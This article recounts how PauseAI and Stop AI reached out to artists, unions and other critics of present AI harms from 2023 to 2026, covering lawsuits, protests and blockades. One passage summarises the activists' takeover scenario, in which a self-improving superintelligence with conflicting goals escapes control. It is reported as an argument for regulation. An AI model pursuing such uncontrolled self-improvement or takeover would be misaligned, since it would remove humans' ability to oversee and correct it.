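# How Pause and Stop-AI Activists Took Up Jobs, Art and Child Safety, 2023 to 2026

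## The activist groups and the two camps of AI critics

PauseAI is a network of local activist groups that wants governments to agree on an international pause in training the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in 2023 because he feared existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Two activists started Stop AI in San Francisco in 2024. The group uses civil disobedience and demands a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

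Both groups began by campaigning against the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Between 2023 and 2026 they also took up present harms, which AI already causes or is plainly starting to cause, such as lost work, copied art and harm to children. They marched or signed statements with people who care mainly about those harms. It is unclear whether these people joined the campaign for a pause or a ban, and whether the groups kept their own demands clear while trying to recruit them.

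The growth of PauseAI's protests does not by itself show that the protesters' concerns broadened. Five people attended its protest in Brussels in May 2023, and hundreds marched in London with PauseAI UK in November 2026, according to *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, a report from the Albanian service of the Turkish news agency Anadolu. But a marcher who spoke to the agency talked about existential risk and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), much as the five in Brussels had.

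### The open letter and PauseAI's first demand

PauseAI took its central idea from *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter drew 31,810 signatures.

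The institute first asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda and "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones," and then asked about nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. It also wanted watermarks on synthetic media, outside audits and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

Meindertsma's group started with a narrower focus than the letter. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he had worked as a database engineer and co-founded an online platform for democratic decision-making. A talk by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom first made him worry about AI, and after ChatGPT appeared he put his job on hold and opened a group on the messaging service Discord. By the time of the Brussels protest it had about 140 members. He told Politico that most of them had a background in AI safety or worked in tech (Volpicelli, 2023, *The rag-tag group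 trying to pause AI in Brussels*). One of the five protesters worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch foundation, and another said he studied robotics. Their placard read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable."

The leaders of the two most prominent national groups both had roots in AI safety and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (2025) describes Holly Elmore of PauseAI US as a former animal welfare activist and Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK as an AI safety researcher. Elmore has grown critical of both communities.

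Protesters chose Microsoft's Brussels office because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In its press release, PauseAI (2023) claimed that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that superhuman AI would end humanity, and asked whether anyone would board a plane with those odds. The release did not mention artists, children or lost jobs. PauseAI asked governments to hold a summit and impose a pause, arguing that companies in a race would not stop on their own. This was already a tougher demand than the letter's, which was directed first at the laboratories.

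In July 2023 Meindertsma and Otto Barten, the director of the Existential Risk Observatory, set out the demand at length in TIME. They argued that a human-level AI could do almost any intellectual task, including AI research, so it could improve AI further. Nobody has established a limit to that loop, they said, and it might end in a superintelligence. If such a system's goals conflicted with human interests, humanity could die out as a side effect, as other species have when people expanded farming. They added that no laboratory yet knew how to give a system that powerful the right goals. They therefore wanted governments to prohibit the training of any model likely to exceed GPT-4, judged by the computing power used to train it. Under their proposal, the United States and Britain could act at once, and a treaty and an international agency would follow. Training could resume only once regulators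 were sure that a given model would not lead to an uncontrolled takeover.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the case relied too heavily on a "god-like AI". Barten and Meindertsma had compared a contest with superintelligence to a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, in which people can predict the result but not the moves. The reader answered that they can predict the result only because Carlsen has a long record of beating opponents, and no such record exists for a war between humans and AI. This objection is relevant to the later search for allies because the article gave readers who doubted the extinction argument no other reason to want a pause.

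PauseAI (2024) added details in a proposal of October 2024. It wanted all UN member states to sign the treaty, and it modelled the agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to approve large training runs and new model releases. A system would count as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or if its abilities would probably exceed GPT-4's. Narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images, would remain legal.

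### The reply to the letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* first in the footnote supporting its opening claim about "profound risks". Emily M. Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote the 2021 paper about the environmental costs and biases of large language models, which they believed string words together by probability without understanding them. On 31 March 2023 the four published a reply to the letter through DAIR, an AI ethics research institute.

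DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* calls the harms of AI "real and present" and attributes them to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* (2023) quotes the harms the statement refers to: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to enrich a few firms, synthetic media spreads and damages the supply of reliable information, and power becomes concentrated among a few people.

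The four were closer to the institute on policy than the tone suggests. They agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarking, and pointed out that they had proposed these in 2021, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* (2023). They objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds drowned out those recommendations. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She also complained that nobody could tell what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. PauseAI's 2024 thresholds address her complaint about vagueness but not the one about active harms.

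The four also objected to the idea of a pause itself. They saw AI development as a series of decisions that companies make for profit, rather than a fixed path on which society can only choose the speed, and they wanted people to dispute the direction. On that view, a pause could succeed completely and still leave the same companies in charge of what comes next. PauseAI has a partial answer, since it wants AI under democratic control before training resumes, but in 2023 its speakers put the odds of extinction first.

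### Why two camps are too few

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) opens with this exchange as the best-known clash between two apparent camps. People in the AI safety camp are mainly concerned about existential or catastrophic risk from future AI. The AI ethics camp consists of researchers and campaigners who focus mainly on present harms and the power of the companies behind them.

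They do find real differences between the camps, the deepest probably being over how likely it is that anyone will build AI agents that people cannot control. Safety researchers generally expect this to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while ethics researchers consider the chance negligible or nonexistent for the foreseeable future. This difference leads to disagreements about urgency, money and good faith. The camps also differ in their values. Safety researchers tend to count the interests of the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics researchers put first the people who carry the heaviest burdens now.

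But Bristow and her or his co-authors reject the picture of two opposed blocs.

Both camps distrust the companies' promises, worry about competitive pressure and often support the same regulation. People within each camp also disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, or whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic. Many people fit neither stereotype. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the institute's letter also cited, takes existential dangers such as climate change seriously. She criticised the letter because, as she told Reuters, AI far below human-level intelligence can worsen them.

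Bristow and colleagues also report that some ethics researchers would cooperate only if the safety camp admitted that talk of extinction benefits AI companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from copyright or surveillance. Bristow and colleagues believe that only a minority rejects cooperation outright, but they give no count and withheld some references because the subject was sensitive.

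Publication records are less encouraging. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. A handful of authors accounted for most of the links between the two fields. Specialists in any two fields tend to write with their own colleagues, so the figure shows separation more than hostility. The camps do have some subjects in common. In a set of 3,555 papers, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) identifies several research problems that both work on. All of this evidence concerns AI researchers, who are a minority of the people a street movement might recruit.

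### Who the newcomers might be

The term "ethics-aligned" could describe anyone who comes to a pause protest because of present harms. It groups these people together even though very different things would persuade them.

Ethics researchers and institutes, such as Gebru and DAIR, have publicly rejected the letter's premises. To win their support, PauseAI would have to change their minds about AGI or convince them that a pause serves their own aims, perhaps as a check on corporate power.

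Artists, unions and parents are affected groups, meaning that they have a direct stake in a present harm, and they may belong to neither camp. An illustrator can want companies to stop training on her drawings without believing anything about superintelligence. PauseAI's 2024 proposal already included a ban on training with copyrighted material, which would suit her. The group recommended the ban partly because it would slow progress towards superintelligence. National Nurses United, an American union, appears among the partners in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a call for a protest in October 2026.

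The same list includes the Sunrise Movement, which campaigns on climate, and the environmental group Food & Water Watch. Left-wing and climate campaigners like these bring their own members and grievances against large corporations, and AI is one of their several targets. In Britain, Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* (2026) criticises data centres, copyright problems and harm to marginalised groups, and calls for democratic oversight but not a pause.

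Sociologists call the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, such as jobs or extinction, a frame. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes how Occupy London protesters at St Paul's Cathedral combined, or "laminated", anti-capitalist and religious frames and so widened their support, and it suggests that campaigners could join grievances about AI in the same way. The suggestion is an analogy, unsupported by any trial on AI protests. It also leaves open what people who respond to one frame think of the other.

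### How to tell joining from blurring

Attendance is the weakest sign that a newcomer has joined. A nurse at a march may have come about staffing and may disagree with the speaker on the stage. It is a stronger sign when an organisation puts its name to an event or statement, though how strong depends on the wording. The strongest sign is when a person or organisation adopts the demand for a pause in training the most powerful systems, which someone can do for the sake of jobs alone. For Stop AI, the equivalent is support for a permanent ban on AGI. Each kind of newcomer also needs separate evidence, because a union's endorsement does not show whether ethics researchers have joined.

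A group's aims can blur in several ways, most plainly when its demand changes. New wording doesn't always change the demand. By February 2025 PauseAI (2025) had replaced "more powerful than GPT-4" in its headline demand with "the most powerful general AI systems". Companies had passed GPT-4 by then, so the old threshold could no longer serve as a stopping point. The new phrase is vaguer, but PauseAI was still asking for a halt to training until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. Asking only for labels on AI images or for retraining schemes would have been a different demand.

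A group can also keep a demand on its website while people at a shared protest miss it among the other demands. The test is whether a stranger could tell from a joint statement, a list of speakers or a set of placards that one of the organisers wants training to stop.

Volpicelli's report on the Brussels protest described only five people on a street corner, but it included both of their demands, a stop to ever more powerful systems and a treaty. In November 2025, PauseAI supporters complained that Transformer had labelled them "anti-AI" when they oppose only AGI, and the publication amended its guide to make clear that not all the groups oppose every form of AI. Fortune (2026) also used the inaccurate label in April 2026, after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive that both groups condemned, but it told readers that PauseAI wants to halt "dangerous frontier AI".

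## 2023: a plan to slow AI by backing artists' lawsuits

Artists had started fighting AI companies before PauseAI held its first protest. In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other illustrators filed a class action against the companies behind the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, alleging that they had trained their models on copyrighted pictures without permission. Fortune (2023) profiled one of the three, Kelly McKernan, who had found images online that closely resembled McKernan's own work. Strangers had apparently made them by typing the artist's name into a generator. The Concept Art Association, which represents artists in the entertainment industry, raised more than $270,000 from the public to hire a lobbyist in Washington, according to *Progress in the fight against unethical AI* (Combrinck, 2025).

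Hollywood's screenwriters had a union, so they could strike as well as lobby. *Your boss wants AI to replace you*, a Los Angeles Times column from the picket line in May 2023, describes how the Writers Guild of America asked studios to promise not to replace writers with AI. The studios offered an annual meeting about technology instead. Writers expected the studios to generate a poor script with AI and then hire them to fix it, since a rewrite pays less than an original script. After a strike of several months, the guild won protections against this.

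Most artists have no union to bargain for them. The digital rights group Fight for the Future announced a protest on their behalf for 2 October 2023 in *Music and human rights leaders to hold Monday AI Day Of Action*, and led it with United Musicians and Allied Workers. The organisers wanted Congress to deny large corporations copyright in works with significant AI-made content, so that studios and labels would have a reason to keep paying people. The Human Artistry Campaign, which also began in 2023 and includes the American record companies' trade association, wanted AI companies to buy licences. Freelancers and record companies wanted different things from copyright law, but neither campaign asked anyone to stop training more powerful models. The musicians' organiser Zack Nestel-Patt called AI "an existential threat", but he meant a threat to musicians' livelihoods.

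### Ellen's proposal

Remmelt Ellen thought that people who feared extinction should pay for lawsuits like Andersen's. He had co-founded AI Safety Camp, where newcomers try out research on AI risk, and he argued that nobody could keep AGI under control in the long run. In mid-2023 he posted *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI-scaling* on the funding site Manifund, asking donors for a starter budget. That September he made the case on the Effective Altruism Forum, where some people had said that outside communities would not restrict AI effectively, because they did not share the goal of preventing extinction. Ellen replied that artists, data workers and others were already restricting it.

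Ellen argued that companies build general-purpose models by copying huge amounts of text and pictures from the web, including copyrighted works and personal details. Laws against much of this copying already exist, he said, so people whose work or data a company took can sue without waiting for new legislation or a treaty. If they win damages or an injunction (a court order to stop), the company has to pay for its data or do without it, which makes larger models more expensive and slower to build. Safety researchers then have more time to find out whether AI can be controlled, and how.

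By his count, creators had filed six class actions in the United States. He also cited a prediction market, where people bet on future events. It gave a 24% chance that copyright law would make generative AI trained on scraped art illegal in the United States in 2027. Ellen's plan could work even if no court banned anything, since a lawsuit can still cost a company money and take up its time.

He preferred lawsuits to safety regulation because companies help write the rules and often assess their own risks. He thought that in court they could only try not to lose. He compared this to the Sierra Club's campaign against American coal plants, in which the environmental group sued one plant after another over whatever violations it could find.

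Besides copyright law, Ellen wanted to use employment and whistleblowing law on behalf of underpaid or misled workers, product-safety and false-advertising law against harmful uses, and environmental law against polluting data centres. He put data first because he knew of more than 25 organisations already working on it and thought the violations fairly easy to prove. He expected product cases to be harder, since AI companies' terms of service complicate who is liable, and environmental cases to take years to arrive.

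The plan was also meant to improve relations with the AI ethics camp. Ethics researchers had been helping artists but had little money, and they resented how much there was in AI safety while its donors ignored harms that were already happening. Ellen thought that funding artists unconditionally would ease the quarrel, though he did not expect the two camps ever to like each other. By then he had talked with leaders of the Concept Art Association, the Authors Guild and DAIR, the institute that had published the reply to the pause letter.

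### Was data mining already illegal in Europe?

Ellen considered the European Union the best place to sue and told the forum's readers that commercial text and data mining was illegal there. This was wrong as a general statement. Text and data mining is the automated analysis of large collections of material, and it usually involves copying them. Article 4 of the European Union's *Measures to adapt exceptions and limitations to the digital and cross-border environment*, part of the 2019 copyright directive, requires member states to permit such copying of any work the user can lawfully access, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved the use, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains that the permission applies whatever the commercial motive.

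Ellen relied on a rule from a 2001 directive that exceptions to copyright must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner's interests. The 2019 directive keeps that rule in force. A lawyer could argue that a company breaks the rule by training an image generator on illustrators' work and then competing with them. That argument would still have to succeed in court, but Ellen presented it as settled law. Artists who had opted out, or whose work a company had taken from a pirate site, would have had a much simpler case.

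European rightholders have since won at least one important ruling. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a suit brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics, that this infringed copyright, and that the mining exception did not cover those copies. The ruling supports Ellen's instinct about Europe, but companies may still mine works whose owners have not opted out, provided their models do not store the works.

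### The objections

Matthew Barnett had warned against this kind of alliance in December 2022, after digital artists staged a mass protest on the portfolio site ArtStation. In *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, Barnett (2022) wrote that AI progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and that it matters which of these a law restricts. He argued that artists want rules that protect their incomes, so their rules would restrict the dangerous parts of AI development only by coincidence. If copyright law limited training to public-domain works, a model might resemble a person from more than 95 years ago, and researchers might lose data they need to make AI safe. A bad law could also be hard to replace. Barnett did not object to people who said they wanted to delay AI for a different reason from the artists. He also granted that backing the artists' rules might be a sensible,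 if desperate, choice if very powerful AI was less than five years away.

Several readers thought he had misdescribed the artists. One commenter pointed out that most artists wanted companies to ask permission and pay them, and had not called for a ban on copyrighted training data. Another argued that a strong restriction on data would clearly slow AI, while any damage to safety research was speculative.

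Ellen met different objections on the forum. One reader thought courts were badly suited to sudden danger because they usually act after someone has been harmed, while an AI system might abruptly become much more dangerous, perhaps inside a laboratory before anyone outside had used it. Ellen accepted that this followed for anyone who expected such a jump, but he did not expect one. The same reader noted that a model trained on geothermal power is just as dangerous as one trained on coal. Ellen agreed, and said he also had other kinds of pollution from hardware in mind.

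The reader also pointed out that a lost case can set a precedent and make the next one harder. Ellen called this a strong point and had listed the same risk in his funding request. He thought the illustrators' American lawsuit had already suffered from technical mistakes, such as describing a generator's pictures as mosaics. He wanted to prepare a case slowly and carefully in the EU, where earlier judgments generally do not bind later courts.

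Someone else feared that "nuisance lawsuits" would alienate sympathetic employees at the AI labs, whose help the safety camp would need if public pressure ever worked. Ellen answered that years of friendly relations had mostly helped the labs grow. He said that animal welfare groups get commitments from companies by confronting them. His critic conceded that the safety camp had relied too heavily on quiet influence, but still opposed the lawsuits, expecting them to be only a minor nuisance.

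The objection that best anticipated later events was that royalties might satisfy most artists while the risk of extinction remained. The commenter who raised it wanted money to go to a campaign for an indefinite global pause, an idea that PauseAI's supporters developed in 2024 into a single demand for people with many different grievances. Ellen replied that artists wanted companies to ask for their consent, and that the ones he spoke to did not want large generative models reproducing their work at all. He also thought a global pause would be far harder to arrange than a lawsuit, noting that governments took from 1946 to 1968 to reach a nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The commenter thought the courts were too slow as well, but offered to contribute if any case was likely to finish within six to twelve months.

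The most persuasive defence of Ellen came from a reader who compared the safety camp to an environmental group trying to stop a coal plant. Locals are furious because the plant will spoil their view, and they have noticed that the developer lacks proper planning permission. Unlike the environmentalists, they would be satisfied if the developer moved the plant elsewhere. The reader argued that the environmentalists should still support them, because lawsuits and protests delay the developer and cost it money, and new sites are hard to find. The locals might even join the wider cause. The comparison depends heavily on the shortage of sites, because if the developer can easily build ten miles away, the locals will be satisfied but emissions will be the same.

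### The money

Ellen seems not to have raised the money he sought on Manifund. He had asked for $40,000 to pay himself for six months and listed four further projects at $40,000 to $48,000 each, including research for a European copyright case and support for Tony Trupia, who was suing OpenAI without a lawyer. All the donations on his Manifund page went to AI Safety Camp, not the lawsuits. One commenter offered him $500 outside the site to reward his courage in criticising a community he depended on for funding. Another said they would much rather pay him to lead a protest march, and doubted that someone who regularly insulted that community on social media was the right person to build bridges.

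In October 2024, Ellen still listed funding for EU lawyers as in his "pipeline" (*Remmelt's Quick takes*, 2024). In the same post, he recommended PauseAI, Stop AI, DAIR, the Concept Art Association and the legal nonprofit Foxglove to donors. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *Grantee Database*, Foxglove received €160,000 in January 2026, partly to help newsrooms challenge Google for using their content without consent. That money came from a funder concerned with present harms, so Ellen's idea that safety donors could calm the quarrel by paying for artists' lawsuits remains largely untested.

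### What the lawsuits did to training

Artists and authors sued without the safety camp's money, and their cases still tested the other half of the plan, which was to use lawsuits to slow AI. Within weeks of Ellen's forum post, Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the illustrators' claims, including those against Midjourney, for lack of evidence (Griffin, 2023, *Artists copyrights claims against Generative AI companies mostly dismissed*). The illustrators rewrote their complaint, and in August 2024 Orrick let their main copyright claims go ahead.

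The largest result came from a lawsuit over books. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in August 2024. In the summer of 2025, Judge William Alsup found that training AI on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the deal covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several people have since appealed the approval.

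This settlement was the largest known copyright recovery in American history, but it penalized piracy and did not stop AI training. Alsup held that AI companies may train on books they have bought legally, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). A company can therefore avoid paying $3,000 for each pirated book by buying copies, and Anthropic had already bought and scanned printed books in bulk. The sum was also too small to hold back Anthropic, which announced $13 billion of new investment in September 2025, the same month Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval. Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, told Agence France-Presse that she welcomed the decision because it would let the company "focus on developing safe AI systems", according to drwebdomain.blog's *Media Roundup & Statements* (2025), which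 reproduces her statement.

The case was also too slow for the commenter who had wanted a result within a year. Preliminary approval came thirteen months after the filing, and final approval came almost two years after it.

American courts could still restrict AI training further. Silicon Canals points out that Alsup's view of training does not bind other courts, and Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that copyright owners have brought dozens of similar cases. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against another group of authors, but only because they had produced too little evidence that its models damaged the market for their books. He thought authors with better evidence would often win. If they do, companies might need permission for much of what they train on, which would come closer to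 the restriction Ellen hoped for.

Even then, many rightholders would probably sell that permission. The Copyright Alliance's *How Creators and Creative Industries Are Pushing Back Against AI Theft* surveys campaigns up to 2026, many of which ask for consent, credit and payment. In Britain, more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album and 10,000 writers published an empty book to protest against a government plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work without paying. The government backed away from the plan in March 2026. The alliance represents copyright owners and has an interest in licensing, so it may give too little attention to artists who want nothing to do with AI. The illustrator Molly Crabapple, for instance, told the Los Angeles Times in 2023 that there was no ethical way to use the main image generators. But an artist who refuses a licence withholds only her own work,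 and a company can still train on the work of artists who accept.

The coal-plant comparison has fit data centres better. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) reports that local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned data-centre construction in the United States in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Residents worried about their water and their electricity bills. Although Ellen had put environmental cases last on his list, a delayed data centre is closer to what he wanted than a payment for books. But the figures count planned spending, and a company that loses one site may still find another.

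## 2024: one pause for every harm, and the founding of Stop AI

Ellen's 2023 plan would have given each injured group its own lawsuit. In 2024 Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, wanted all the groups to demand a pause instead. She made the case to WIRED that May, the month of the protests in thirteen countries that TIME covered in *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024). Elmore thought the movement should have room for artists and writers as well as people who fear extinction. She argued that they had all suffered the same injustice, because AI companies had never asked for their consent. A pause would address all their complaints, so nobody had to decide which was the most serious.

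Elmore went into more detail on the Effective Altruism Forum in November. A reader who doubted that AI would cause extinction, but worried about misinformation, plagiarism, lost jobs and climate costs, asked how Elmore planned to appeal to people with those views. Elmore replied that PauseAI US was already a coalition of people who wanted a pause "for whatever reason they may have". It included artists, climate activists, campaigners against deepfakes, diplomats concerned about inequality between rich and poor countries, and members of the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA who wanted control over digital copies of themselves. She didn't say how many people were in each group. She said existential risk was her own main fear and that of most leaders across the PauseAI groups.

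She reasoned that more powerful AI could go wrong in so many ways, some of them unpredictable, that people should prefer a remedy that doesn't depend on guessing which harm comes first. She considered the feud between AI ethics and AI safety silly, since both camps would gain if companies stopped building stronger models before they understood them. Newcomers had to accept much less to agree with this than with PauseAI's 2023 case, which had offered nothing to people who doubted the extinction argument.

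A weakness of the appeal to consent is that it covers two complaints with different remedies. An illustrator whose drawings went into a training set can settle her complaint by selling permission at a price she accepts. No individual can settle a complaint about the risk of extinction, because the risk falls on everyone and only governments could accept or refuse it on the public's behalf. An artist who marches with a PauseAI volunteer over consent might therefore stop once a company offers her a licence.

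Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK connected the two causes differently, seeing artists' losses as early signs of something worse. Those losses are fair evidence that companies will release products that take people's work, and that AI can do jobs many people thought were safe, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an AI system could escape human control. Miller's version also treats the artist's loss mainly as a warning to everyone else, which is close to what the AI ethics camp had complained about in 2023.

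### What a halt would do for two workers

Suppose an illustrator's commissions fall from 40 a year to 25 (invented numbers) because some of her clients have switched to an image generator that is already on sale. Governments then adopt PauseAI's October 2024 proposal and ban training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.

The generator is already trained, so the halt leaves it on the market and doesn't bring back the 15 commissions. If five more clients switch to the generator next year, she loses their commissions too, because the existing model is enough to replace her. The company might even be able to improve its product. PauseAI exempted narrow systems without saying whether image generators count as narrow, and any model below all of PauseAI's limits would stay legal either way.

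The halt would protect her from a future general model that could handle work the current generator does badly, such as keeping a character consistent throughout a picture book. If ten of her remaining commissions involve such work, the halt might save them.

PauseAI's proposed ban on training with copyrighted material would not bring back her 15 lost commissions either, unless it also covered models that companies had already trained. If it didn't, she would need a court or regulator to withdraw the product, and even then her clients might not come back. She could also ask for compensation.

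A claims handler at an insurance company would gain far more. Suppose no existing model can do his job, but his employer expects to buy one in two years that can. If that model has to be more powerful than GPT-4, he keeps his job for as long as the halt lasts. He can support the halt for that reason without having any opinion about superintelligence.

His protection is also limited. The employer might get enough out of existing models by building better software around them. A commenter discussing *Is pausing AI possible* estimated that even a strictly enforced limit on computing power would only make AI development two to four times slower, because developers would spread training across many sites and use their hardware more efficiently. At that pace, the claims handler would have four to eight years instead of two.

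PauseAI had partly anticipated this problem. Its proposal also covers any model likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities, however little computing power it needs. An inspector can count chips more easily than predict abilities, though. PauseAI also wanted governments to consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods and limiting advances in computer hardware, in case superintelligence became cheap enough to train at home.

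The claims handler would face the problem again when the pause ended, because even a safe system under democratic control could process insurance claims. Whether he kept his job would then depend on what voters and governments chose to do with the system. Until a pause begins, every stronger model that goes on sale also puts more workers in the illustrator's position.

A pause would therefore address harms that require a more powerful model than any available today, such as extinction, the automation of jobs that current systems can't do, and new kinds of fraud or persuasion. It would partly help with copying and pollution, because companies would stop collecting data and using electricity for the largest new training runs. It would do almost nothing about deepfakes from existing software, bias in systems already in use, or the electricity that current models consume.

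Elmore was right that a pause doesn't conflict with any of these causes. But a campaign has limited time and money, and making a pause its only demand puts future harms first, even if nobody explicitly ranked them.

### The Pentagon protest

PauseAI US had tried a wider appeal before Elmore spoke to WIRED. On 12 February 2024, dozens of people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco office as employees left work. VentureBeat reported that PauseAI had organised the protest with No AGI, a group led by Sam Kirchner, and that the protesters pleaded with engineers to stop working on advanced AI. They also demanded that OpenAI stop working with the Pentagon. In January, the company had deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy, and within days news broke that the Pentagon was a client.

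The Pentagon demand soon drew criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum. One member pointed out that OpenAI was working with the Pentagon's research agency on open-source cybersecurity tools and was discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. OpenAI's policy still prohibited using its services to develop weapons. The protest announcement mentioned none of this, and at first it wrongly said that OpenAI had changed its charter. The critic, who had raised concerns about the wording with Elmore beforehand, reported that three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because they thought OpenAI's military work might be helping Israel. They might have stayed home if they had known what the work was.

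Elmore replied that she had been too immersed in the subject to realise that people would assume the work involved weapons, and that she was "chagrined at having miscommunicated". She had meant the Pentagon demand as a small request alongside the large one. It attracted a few people from outside AI safety, but they came for the small request, so their attendance doesn't show that they wanted a pause.

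Kirchner made a different argument at the same protest. He told VentureBeat that if AGI did everything for everyone, people wouldn't need jobs and would lose much of the meaning in their lives. He called this "the psychological threat", and according to the announcement, it applied even if AGI killed nobody. Kirchner preferred research on whole brain emulation, or reproducing how a human brain works in a computer.

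This argument led Kirchner to a stronger demand than that of Elmore, who wanted an indefinite global pause until AGI was safe. He wanted nobody to build AGI at all, because even a safe one would take away people's work.

### The quarrel over breaking the law

Stop AI grew out of No AGI later in 2024. Transformer calls No AGI an informal hashtag, while VentureBeat treated it as a political group led by Kirchner, so it was probably a loose organisation at most. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Kirchner founded Stop AI with Guido Reichstadter, whom he had met through PauseAI. In 2022 Reichstadter had gone on a two-week hunger strike over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

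The two men wanted to use civil disobedience against AI companies, but PauseAI requires its volunteers to obey the law. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. PauseAI US said in a statement, reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, that its leaders had refused to let them take illegal action such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. It also said it had not worked with Stop AI since the new group began.

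Stop AI's blockades started in September 2024. The group listed three blockades in a notice about its founders' trial: a road outside one OpenAI office on 12 September, and the entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October. Reichstadter later spoke of blocking the company's doors "from October to February", according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*, but the notice dates the first blocked entrance to 24 September.

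Ellen, by then one of Stop AI's organisers, explained the October blockade on the Effective Altruism Forum. Protesters would sit down in front of OpenAI's gate at noon on the 21st and wait for the police to arrest them. They would return each time they were released, until they were held in jail to await trial. In court they would plead necessity, a defence for people who commit a crime in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists had tried it with mixed results. Ellen hoped that a win would leave Stop AI free to keep blocking OpenAI's entrances.

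He didn't think blockades alone could stop AI development. He wrote that a small group could make trouble for OpenAI and draw public attention to it, but that many concerned communities would then have to act together to restrict the data, work, uses and hardware that AI depends on. He had held the same view in 2023, except that it hadn't included civil disobedience.

Elmore wanted artists, climate activists and others to support one pause, whereas Ellen expected each community to restrict the part of AI that affected it. The illustrator, whose part would be to restrict the data, would do better under Ellen's version. But such a movement has no single point at which everyone can agree that it has won, and some communities might settle early.

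Stop AI also had a legal use for present harms. Ellen wrote that the defendants would testify about imminent harms and "not just extinction risk". He based the defence on what OpenAI was already doing, accusing it of exploiting people's texts and images, consuming large amounts of energy and generating disinformation and deepfakes. A jury can check claims like these more easily than a forecast. In its own trial notice, however, the group left them out and justified the blockades by saying that OpenAI was "building something that could kill everyone".

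Stop AI's press release for October had the same emphasis. It put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction at more than 99%, and cited polls in which AI experts gave 14% to 30%. Ellen defended the 99% figure as a long-term estimate, but criticised other parts of the release in his own post. He noted that the 14% and the 30% came from different kinds of survey, and that the one behind the 30% had probably attracted respondents who were already worried. The release also suggested that some experts expected AGI within a year, an expectation he thought made no sense.

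One reader warned Ellen that the release would hurt his cause. The reader was glad that the text mentioned present harms, but thought they came so late that anyone who had read the 99% figure would already have dismissed the group as cranks. Another replied that climate activists such as Extinction Rebellion had also gone beyond the scientific evidence and still built a following. Ellen broadly accepted the criticism and said he would use it in future texts.

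The blockades have not brought Stop AI the legal freedom that Ellen hoped for. In 2026 a jury convicted Stop AI member Wynd Kaufmyn of trespassing, interfering with a business and two other offences after protesters chained OpenAI's doors in February 2025, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*.

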